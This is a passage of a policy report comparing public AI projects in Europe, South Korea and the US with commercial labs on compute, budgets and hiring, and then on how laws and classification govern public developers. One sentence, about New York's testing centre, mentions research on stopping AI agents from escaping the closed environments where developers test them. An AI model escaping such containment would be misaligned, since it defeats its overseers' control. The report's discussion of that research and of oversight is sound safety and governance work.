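| 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> (the A100, used for BLOOM) | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Companies rarely publish their training compute, but Epoch AI has estimated it at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). On the middle assumption, a year of EFAI's computing time could train about seven models like GPT-4, but would provide less than a third of the compute used for Grok 4. All five years together would provide about 1.4 times Grok 4's training compute, and by the end of them Grok 4 would be at least six years old. Epoch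 AI's estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so EFAI's annual supply might be close to what Grok 4 needed, or a tenth of it.

This is the most EFAI could do if it used all its computing time on one model. Most of its projects will need repeated small experiments more than a single large run.

### Why scattered processors do less

Libnanews points out that if EFAI's computing hours come from several countries, their value will depend on whether the laboratory can group enough processors together for the most demanding experiments.

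When many processors train one model, each works on different text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. They must combine these changes before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the changes total about 2 terabytes per step. Special cables carry this traffic very quickly inside a data centre, but a link of 100 gigabits per second between two sites would take about 160 seconds.

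If the calculation itself took 20 seconds, the processors would be working for 20 seconds out of every 180. Their utilisation would fall from 40% to about 4%, and the year's total from 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Developers can reduce the delay by letting each site train alone for a while. If the sites combined their changes only every 100 steps, they would lose about 7% of their time. But the copies of the model diverge in between, which can make the final version worse. Compressing the changes also reduces the delay, but it too can lower the model's quality.

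The simplest solution is to keep each model at one site. If ten sites shared the hours equally, each could perform 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, or 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three months. The three-month total is a little over half of what the Swiss used for the first Apertus.

### South Korea's 10,000 processors

South Korea would have fewer processors than EFAI but much faster ones. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) gives the speed of Nvidia's Vera Rubin as 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. At 40% utilization, 10,000 of them would perform 4.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a year and pass California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about eight days.

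That result is too favourable to compare fairly with the European one. The published speed is almost certainly for four-bit numbers, which a chip handles much faster than the 16-bit numbers used in the other estimates. Developers can do some of the training in short formats, but they need longer ones for calculations in which small rounding errors build up.

If the chip's 16-bit speed is a tenth of the published figure, the 10,000 processors would perform 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. That total is three times EFAI's annual supply and slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The processors would reach California's threshold in about 12 weeks.

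The project would therefore have enough computing power to train a model of roughly Grok 4's size in a little over a year, if it did nothing else. But it would also need much of that computing power for experiments and serving users. South Korea has some spare capacity elsewhere. 최 reports that the government spent 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 processors in 2025 and is spending another 2.08 trillion won on 9,704 more in 2026, but several cloud companies operate them and many developers share them.

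### The Energy Department's supercomputers

The US Department of Energy has far more raw computing speed than the other public bodies in the table. In a presentation on the Genesis Mission, Idaho National Laboratory puts the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, using about 230 megawatts of electricity. This is also a low-precision figure, so dividing it by ten, as for the Korean chips, and assuming 40% use gives about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year. If the machines could all work together, they would pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a week.

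The total probably includes machines that are not yet running. If each processor accounts for two kilowatts, 230 megawatts could power 115,000 of them. Each would have to perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to reach the total, which is the published speed of a Vera Rubin. Existing machines such as El Capitan have older processors that would lower the average.

Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is four times as much power as the Energy Department's supercomputers draw combined. Power is only a rough guide to computing, since newer chips do more work per watt, but comparing power avoids the confusion over number formats.

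The department's machines are also spread across several laboratories, where scientists use them for simulations as well as AI. Liu reported that Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, has been outspoken about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers. The $1.2 billion request that both chambers of Congress rejected was meant to pay for several more, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. At $40,000 per chip, that money would have bought at most 30,000 chips.

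### Public budgets and company spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. That was 84% more than a year earlier. South Korea's public investment would cover a day and a half of this spending, and the federal agencies' commitments to Genesis would cover a little over two days. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' forecasts for the whole year to $720–740 billion.

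Europe's plan for seven AI gigafactories is larger. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that up to €10 billion of public money is supposed to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than that combined total in three months, with capital spending of $51.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*.

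These comparisons exaggerate the gap, because the four companies' spending also covers data centres for ordinary cloud customers and, at Amazon, warehouses. Anthropic is a fairer comparison for a project that aims to build one family of models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reported that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, South Korea's $3.5 billion would last ten weeks, or twenty if private investors matched it, and a year of EFAI's private pledges would last about four days.

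At $3 per GPU-hour, Anthropic's spending in those six months would have bought about 3 billion GPU-hours. The European states are considering providing 50 million over the same length of time, one-sixtieth as many. Anthropic uses much of its computing power to answer customers' questions rather than to train models, but those customers also pay for it, and its revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion.

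The gap is likely to grow. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts Anthropic's spending commitments at more than $500 billion over a decade, mostly for computing. Other totals range from about $450 billion, for cloud contracts alone, to thezvi's $800 billion. Even the lowest is more than 100 times the public share of the Korean project.

The public projects still have a chance, since money doesn't translate directly into capability, as Chinese developers have shown. A project that follows others can also copy their published methods and avoid their mistakes. But to lead, it would have to pay for its own failed attempts, which is where the difference in budgets matters most.

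### How the source of money shapes the aim

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each token they use, and much of its growth has come from customers using its models to write software and do office work. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company. Making a model better at programming therefore helps to fund the next one, but making it better at translating between two languages with few speakers probably doesn't, which leaves room for projects such as Apertus.

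Investors have less say over Anthropic's aims than they would in most companies. A single special share gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they could outvote shareholders who wanted quicker profits. Competition may influence the company more than investors do. According to thezvi, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

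The Genesis Mission depends on money that Congress approves each year for specific purposes. Its officials need to convince lawmakers from many states, and have struggled to say what the whole programme will cost. "It's a bigger number than you can see," the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said in April. He planned demonstrations at the White House and in Congress so that people could picture the results.

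Each new sponsor also brings its own goals. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* reported that the Genesis Mission began with 26 scientific challenges and had 33 by July, when other agencies joined. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion in the next, which is nearly a third of the agencies' total. One of the new challenges is to use AI agents to design weapons components faster. The National Science Foundation's spending includes more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for scientific datasets.

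Many agencies have a stake in Genesis, which makes it harder to cancel but also harder to focus on one large model. Its main goal, doubling scientific productivity, is difficult to check. A company can count sales and a developer can run benchmarks, but there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so officials could disagree for years about whether they had met the goal.

South Korea is trying to combine public aims with private investment. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants a Korean model so that the country does not become subordinate to others, while the private investors will presumably want a return. These aims are compatible as long as the model sells well. If Korean companies prefer a cheaper Chinese model, the people running the project will have to decide whether to put profit or national independence first.

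### Hiring

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and thezvi calculates that its annual revenue per employee was more than $6.6 million. At that level, the company can easily justify paying a good researcher a very high salary.

A public laboratory has to pay salaries from a fixed budget. If EFAI received all its private pledges in cash and spent half of each year's €160 million on staff, it could employ 200 people at €400,000 each, including taxes and benefits. That is enough for a serious research laboratory, but EFAI would also need engineers to keep large training runs going, and as a non-profit it can't offer them shares.

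The Élysée wants the laboratory to keep leading researchers in Europe. The laboratory can offer them open publication and the freedom to study ideas that no company would fund, which some of them will value. South Korea's project could offer shares if it becomes a company.

Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports that the US Energy Department is providing $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. This will help the department's laboratories find staff in a few years, though companies can recruit the same people once they are trained.

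### Procurement

Public projects usually have to announce what they want, invite bids, judge them and wait for a budget. The European Commission announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025. The call for bids closed on 12 November 2026, with decisions due by early 2027 and construction later that year, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Operations should start within 18 months, so the first centres may open in 2028, about three years after the announcement.

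South Korea is moving faster. Officials traced their change of mind to April 2026, and The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* reports that they hope to choose a lead developer as early as February 2027 and start in March. Even this schedule takes eleven months, and the leading companies release several new models in that time.

Waiting also costs money when prices rise. The Korean government paid about 115 million won per processor in 2025 and 214 million in 2026, and has budgeted 390 million for the frontier project. Much of the increase reflects newer and faster chips, and the budgets may not cover the same equipment. Officials also attributed the increase to higher memory and storage prices.

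Companies have delays too. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. But a company can sign a contract as soon as its managers agree. Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power over seven to ten years, in many cases even if it doesn't use it. A government that budgets one year at a time would struggle to make the same promise, and suppliers short of chips have good reason to prefer customers that can commit for that long.

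### Changes of government

Gil calls the Genesis Mission "a decade-long endeavor", but President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The mission began with an executive order, which the next president could revoke as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. Gil says the mission cannot succeed at the scale he wants unless Congress adopts it. A law would protect the mission better than an order, although Congress would still have to fund it every year.

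EFAI depends on continued support from seven governments. France, which hosted the launch, elects a new president in April 2027, just as the laboratory is due to open. A new government could find it hard to leave the consortium but fairly easy to offer fewer GPU-hours. Having several members spreads this risk, since they are unlikely to all lose interest at once.

South Korea's plan to buy shares may last longer than a grant, because the next government would own part of a company and lose money if the company failed. That government could still refuse to pay for the next generation of chips.

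Commercial labs depend on investors, who can change their minds faster than voters. When Anthropic filed to sell its shares, concern about high valuations and heavy spending had been growing for weeks, and OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027. Anthropic's cash would cover about seven years of computing at its early 2026 rate of spending, but its long-term contracts will use up the money much sooner unless revenue keeps growing.

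### Whether public projects put more into safety

Supporters of public AI often argue that a laboratory without shareholders can be more careful. There is some logic to this, because EFAI would have no customers to lose, while Anthropic earned $11.6 billion between April and June 2026 and could lose a lot of money by delaying an important model for three months.

The announced budgets don't yet support the claim. In South Korea's, processors and training data account for the full 4.7 trillion won, so money for safety research would have to come from the private contribution unless the ministry changed the plan. The totals for Genesis and EFAI, and Anthropic's $8.95 billion for computing, cover too many activities to show a share for safety. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of advanced AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That may partly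 reflect what investors want to read.

Developers' actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for catastrophic risks but reported no safety tests in its paper on Intern-S2-Preview, while Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI did report some for K2 Think. Anthropic kept Mythos from general use, although it had far more to gain from a release than either institution. These cases suggest that companies don't always put profit first and that public laboratories don't test their models as a matter of course, but they are too few to show that companies are safer.

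Projects that don't seek profit can still have reasons to hurry. A government that started a project to catch up with China, or to avoid depending on the United States, will not want to fall further behind. Officials who need a successful demonstration before the next budget vote also face a deadline. The argument that projects without a profit motive are under less pressure to hurry is strongest for those that aren't in a race, such as Apertus, but their models are also less likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

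A public funder can require spending on safety more directly than a customer or shareholder usually can. When South Korea chooses a lead developer in 2027, it could reserve a tenth of the processors, or 1,000, for safety tests. Each finalist in the national contest is due to receive the same number to build its model.

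## Who oversees a public developer

A government that pays for a model can make safety tests a condition of funding. If it doesn't, the law may not require tests either, because lawmakers wrote most rules for frontier AI with companies in mind. Legislatures, auditors and courts oversee governments in ways they don't oversee companies, but they mostly check spending and legality rather than whether a model is safe, and classification can keep them from seeing the work at all.

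### Public bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes any "public authority, agency or other body", so a ministry, a university or a church can be a provider, whether it charges for the model or gives it away.

It is less clear whether a free public release counts as putting a model on the market. The Act limits that phrase to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which need not involve payment. A company that gives away a model to attract customers is plainly acting commercially, but a university that publishes one for other researchers may not be. Under EU product law, such questions are usually decided case by case, based on how regularly the supplier offers the product and why. A consortium that released a new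 version every year and helped businesses use it would struggle to argue that its releases were non-commercial.

A public body can also become a provider without publishing anything. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer that builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service has also put the model on the market. A tax office that trained a general-purpose model to answer taxpayers' questions would probably be a provider. The Act's preamble makes an exception for models used only for internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a service for others.

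The provider's duties grow with training compute. According to AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even if anyone may download it. Apertus 2.0 could cross that threshold. Its developers are Swiss, but the Act applies to foreign providers that put models on the EU market.

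These definitions date from 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act to simplify how authorities apply it.

### Research and national security

The EU AI Act does not apply to models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development, or to most research and testing before a model reaches the market. The European Future AI Initiative could therefore let its own researchers experiment with a model without taking on a provider's duties. Once it published the parameters, people could use the model for anything, and the Initiative could hardly claim that the model was solely for research.

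This rule suits ordinary university research but not frontier models. Someone could steal a dangerous model, or an employee could misuse it, before its release, when the duties to test and protect it might not yet apply.

The other large exclusion covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. It applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. The Act would still apply to the civilian use of a mixed-purpose system, such as one that a ministry used both to plan military operations and to answer letters from the public.

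The boundary is hardest to find in policing. EU law treats national security, such as stopping a foreign attack, differently from public security, such as fighting crime, and a system that searches for terrorists could serve both. An article on Verfassungsblog argues that this difficulty may limit the exclusion in practice, and that a future court ruling could narrow it. But someone would have to know that a system existed before challenging it in court, and the campaign group Statewatch complains in *Cop out* that the development of AI for security agencies remains largely hidden from the public.

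### Who can fine a public body in Europe

Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* explains that, for most of the Act's rules on AI systems, each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. One country may therefore fine a ministry as it would a company, while another imposes no fine.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, a watchdog for EU institutions, can fine them. According to the copy of Article 100 published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, the money goes into the EU's general budget and the fine must not stop the institution from working effectively. Since the same budget pays for most EU institutions, the embarrassment of a fine would probably matter more than its cost.

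The European Commission is responsible for fines for general-purpose models. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The relevant article has no separate rule for public providers, so a university with little commercial turnover could still be fined up to €15 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

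These are the strongest powers any regulator described here has over a public developer. But the Commission also funds some public developers. If the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge broke the rules, the Commission would have to punish a project it had chosen and paid for.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier models. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer". A developer counts as large if it and the organisations it controls, or that control it, together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

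| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Government bodies | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
| Universities | No exemption | Exemption for academic research at universities in the state | No exemption |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
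| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Every frontier developer has to publish some basic facts when it releases a model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise its risk assessments and regularly tell the state about dangers from models it uses internally. The European rules mostly miss this period of internal use. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the approach as "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

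The laws apply to a "person", so whether they cover a government depends on how they define that word. The Assembly's text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists individuals, companies and associations, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same words. A state agency could therefore train a frontier model in either state without publishing a safety framework.

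California's *SB 53* (2025) does not define "person" in its chapter on frontier developers. California courts sometimes read such general words to exclude public bodies, especially where a law would interfere with government work, so a state agency could reasonably argue that it is exempt. The University of California would have a further argument because the state constitution gives it unusual independence from the legislature.

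A university's obligations may depend on who owns it. In Illinois, Northwestern University, which is private, would have to comply if it trained a large enough model, but the public University of Illinois probably would not. New York exempts accredited universities in the state, public or private, but only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research. Cornell could presumably study a frontier model under the exemption, but not sell access to one. New York also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state runs with universities and private donors.

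For now, the amount of compute used probably matters more than any of these definitions, because no public model is known to have used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Public developers also often start from a company's model. The state laws count fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or plans to use, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A laboratory that spent a few days adapting a finished model would therefore probably have no duties under these laws, even if it made the model better at designing weapons.

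A state that tried to fine a national laboratory for work the Energy Department had ordered would probably lose in court. The US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government directly and limits how they can regulate its contractors, such as the company that runs Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. That company is a "person" under Illinois's law, but all three states exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

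### Federal rules for the government's own AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued AI rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly list of its AI uses. The rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI, which largely determines decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't do this should stop using the system, though its chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

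These rules would help someone whose benefits a faulty system had cut. They are less useful against the dangers of a frontier model because they cover how an agency uses AI and don't limit what it may train. An agency could finish a very large training run before it had a use to put on its list. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases and tells agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier.

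Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, weapons and military command. President Biden approved a separate framework for those in October 2024. It banned a few uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for others. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of policies that resulted from Biden's main AI order, including this framework. It is unclear how much of it agencies still follow.

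### What classification does to public oversight

Governments face several checks that don't depend on AI law. Each becomes weaker when the work is secret:

| Check in the United States | How it normally works | When the project is classified |
|---|---|---|
| Budget votes | Congress can cut or end a programme | The details go into a secret annex, and most members vote without expert advice on it |
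| Inspectors general | They investigate misconduct inside an agency and report to Congress | The public may see only a summary, and the defence secretary can stop some investigations |
| Government Accountability Office | It audits programmes for Congress | It cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence |
| Public-records law | Anyone can request documents and sue if the agency refuses | The agency can withhold classified documents, or decline to say whether they exist |
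| Courts | People can challenge unlawful acts that harm them | They may be unable to prove the harm, and the government can ask the judge to exclude secret evidence |
| Procurement rules | Agencies advertise contracts, and losing bidders can complain | Agencies can skip the advertisement and invite only a few bidders |

Secrecy probably weakens oversight by the courts most. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Someone who suspected that a classified model had put them on a watch list would have the same problem.

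Inspectors general are better placed to oversee a public developer, since they work inside the agency and can hold security clearances. But the president can dismiss them. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Energy Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The head of the Government Accountability Office is more secure, with a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short.

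Public-records law covers federal agencies but not their contractors, including those that run national laboratories. Even for unclassified work, a request for a laboratory's test results succeeds only if the Energy Department holds copies or the laboratory's contract makes the records government property.

These checks are also slow. Congress votes on budgets once a year at most, and a lawsuit over public records can take longer. A 90-day training run could begin and end before any of them had an effect. They are therefore more useful for punishing a careless project afterwards than for stopping a dangerous run.

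### How companies answer to outsiders

A commercial lab has other people to satisfy. Outsiders can compare its conduct with the written promises in its safety framework, and in the three states a large developer can be fined for breaking them. The White House accord adds only voluntary commitments. Outside evaluators test some models before release. Customers can switch suppliers after a bad incident, and investors can sell their shares or refuse to buy more.

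Some of these checks are weaker than they appear. Evaluators often depend on the company for access, and investors may press for an earlier release. Customers notice when a model gives bad answers, but they can't see what it did during internal tests.

Staff may be the most effective check on a company, because they see the work first and can take jobs elsewhere. California law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. The state also has new protections for employees who report a catastrophic danger, but they cover only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside those roles who found a problem would have to rely on older whistleblower laws.

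A scientist who resigns from a classified project must still keep its secrets, and could go to prison for telling a journalist about a failed safety test. If the government had merged all the leading labs into that project, the scientist would also have no similar employer to join.

Public projects could choose to adopt some of these arrangements. A laboratory without customers can still publish a safety framework and invite evaluators, and Apertus is already more open to outside checks than any leading commercial model. Investors and customers are harder to replace, and the nearest equivalent is a legislature that scrutinizes a project before renewing its budget.

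### One training run, four developers

Suppose four developers each train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and release it in the United States and Europe in 2028:

- a California company with $1 billion in annual revenue
- a US national laboratory in Illinois, run by a contractor
- a consortium of public universities in the European Union
- an American non-profit that churches and their supporters fund with less than $500 million a year.

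The training run is three times the American size threshold and 30 times the European one, so all four models meet the size threshold in every law described above.

| Duty | Company | National laboratory | University consortium | Church-funded non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework under state law | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear in California; probably not elsewhere | No |
| Publish a report when releasing the model under state law | Yes, with risk assessments | Doubtful | Unclear in California; probably not elsewhere | Yes, basic facts only |
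| Report critical incidents to the states | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear in California; probably not elsewhere | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year in Illinois | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not | No |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents under EU law | Yes | Only if the release is commercial, and hard to enforce | Only if the release is commercial | Only if the release is commercial |
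| Answer public-records requests | No | Partly | Usually, under national law | No |
| Win public money in a budget process | No | Yes | Mostly | No |

The company has the most duties, but the American fines would be small relative to its revenue. A $3 million fine for a repeated violation would be 0.3% of its revenue, while the maximum European fine would be 3%, or $30 million.

Most of the rules do not apply to the national laboratory because its work is federal, even though a company operates it. The Energy Department would supervise the training run and could set stricter conditions than any of the three states. But the department would also be the customer, and its officials might have promised Congress a result. If the model were classified instead of released, European law would no longer apply, and outsiders might never learn of the training run.

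The university consortium's European duties depend heavily on whether its release counts as "commercial activity". If it does, the consortium has nearly the same duties as the company. If not, it might have none of them, although its model would be just as easy to misuse. Its members would still answer to national auditors and education ministries, but these usually check whether a university spent its money properly, not whether its model could help someone make a virus.

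The revenue threshold can produce odd results for the non-profit. On the hypothetical processor used in earlier calculations, the run would take about 210 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $600 million at $3 an hour. If donations count as revenue, the non-profit would become a large frontier developer the year after donors gave the whole sum, but not if they gave $300 million in each of two years. The law would require a safety framework and, in Illinois, an audit in the first case but not the second, even though the model would be identical.

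The non-profit would also risk little by ignoring the duties it does have. All three states fine only large developers for breaking the main safety duties, so a smaller developer that failed to report a critical incident would face no such fine. An employee could still sue it for retaliation. A state attorney general can also act against a charity that misuses its assets, but that power wasn't designed for AI safety.

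### New York's testing programme

In November 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched what Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls the first state-run AI testing programme in the United States. More than 80 scientists will contribute through a centre at Binghamton University, a public university, using Empire AI's computers. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, they will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether they can be manipulated, are likely to produce dangerous results or threaten privacy. Greg Morrisett, who co-chairs the centre, also wants to study mathematical ways to stop AI agents from escaping the closed environments where developers test them.

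The centre began in January 2026 with a $30 million gift from donors and $25 million from New York's state university system, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. The $55 million total is more than five times the federal testing centre's annual budget, though it is start-up money and not a yearly sum.

Hochul said in January that the centre would help show whether AI served the public good, "particularly in public sector applications", so testing a government's model would suit its purpose. It could do so only with access to the model. Engadget points out that the programme can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, and New York's new law won't give it access to unreleased models.

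This limit makes some public models easier to test than commercial ones. The centre could download Apertus and examine its training data as well as its answers, and do much the same with the Energy Department's Genesis-Science-1 if Arcee publishes the model as promised. With a closed commercial model, researchers can normally only ask questions and study the replies. But a state university has no right to enter a federal laboratory, so it could not test a classified model.

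The centre might also find it awkward to test a model built on Empire AI's computers. Tom Secunda, who led the donors behind the centre, chairs Empire AI's board, and the centre needs those computers for its own work. It could still test such a model fairly, but an outside reviewer would make the result more convincing.

### Closing the gaps

The simplest change would be for state laws to adopt the European Union's definition of a developer, which includes public bodies. States could do this for their own agencies and universities, but only Congress could impose comparable duties on federal laboratories.

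California could also replace the revenue test. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, which will review the definitions every year, to keep the definition of "large frontier developer" focused on "well-resourced" developers. The department could recommend using a developer's annual budget or its spending on computing instead. Either test would apply more consistently to the non-profit in the example.

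Independent testing of government models would be more demanding. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers, but no outside body has a general right to test a model that the agency trains or adapts. Congress could give that right to experts with security clearances whose jobs and careers don't depend on the agency. They would need access to the model, enough computing power to run their own tests, and the right to report a failure without the agency's permission.

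The Illinois audit rules show how outsiders could inspect sensitive work. A developer must show its auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. But it may require the auditor to read this material on its premises, and it may forbid copying or note-taking. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. A government could use similar terms for a classified model and also require auditors to have security clearances.

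Reports to legislators could cover very large training runs, failed safety tests and serious incidents. US law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, and an AI law could copy that requirement. A 72-hour reporting deadline, like the one in New York and Illinois, would let lawmakers ask questions while a run was still under way.

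*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* adds protection for staff who raise concerns. Federal law generally protects contractor employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending this to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This could protect an engineer who sees worrying signs in a frontier model but can't say exactly what it will do. She also wants a dissent procedure that must resolve complaints and has someone else present them, so that the employee can stay anonymous.

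Governments can fairly object that some of this work has to stay secret. A report describing exactly how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone repeat it. Publishing the weaknesses of a military system would help an enemy, and each new inspector is another person a foreign intelligence service might recruit. Companies have similar worries, and the state laws let them remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

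The objection is much stronger against publishing test results than against letting overseers inspect them. A government can keep a result from the public and still show it to a cleared auditor and a congressional committee. It could also publish the date of a test and whether the model passed, without explaining how to repeat the dangerous part.

How well secret oversight works depends on what the overseers can do with the information. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government was interpreting a surveillance law. He could not legally explain what he meant, and the public found out only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked classified documents. A committee that learned of a dangerous AI project could be in the same position, unless the law also gave it the power to stop the training run or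 cut its funding.
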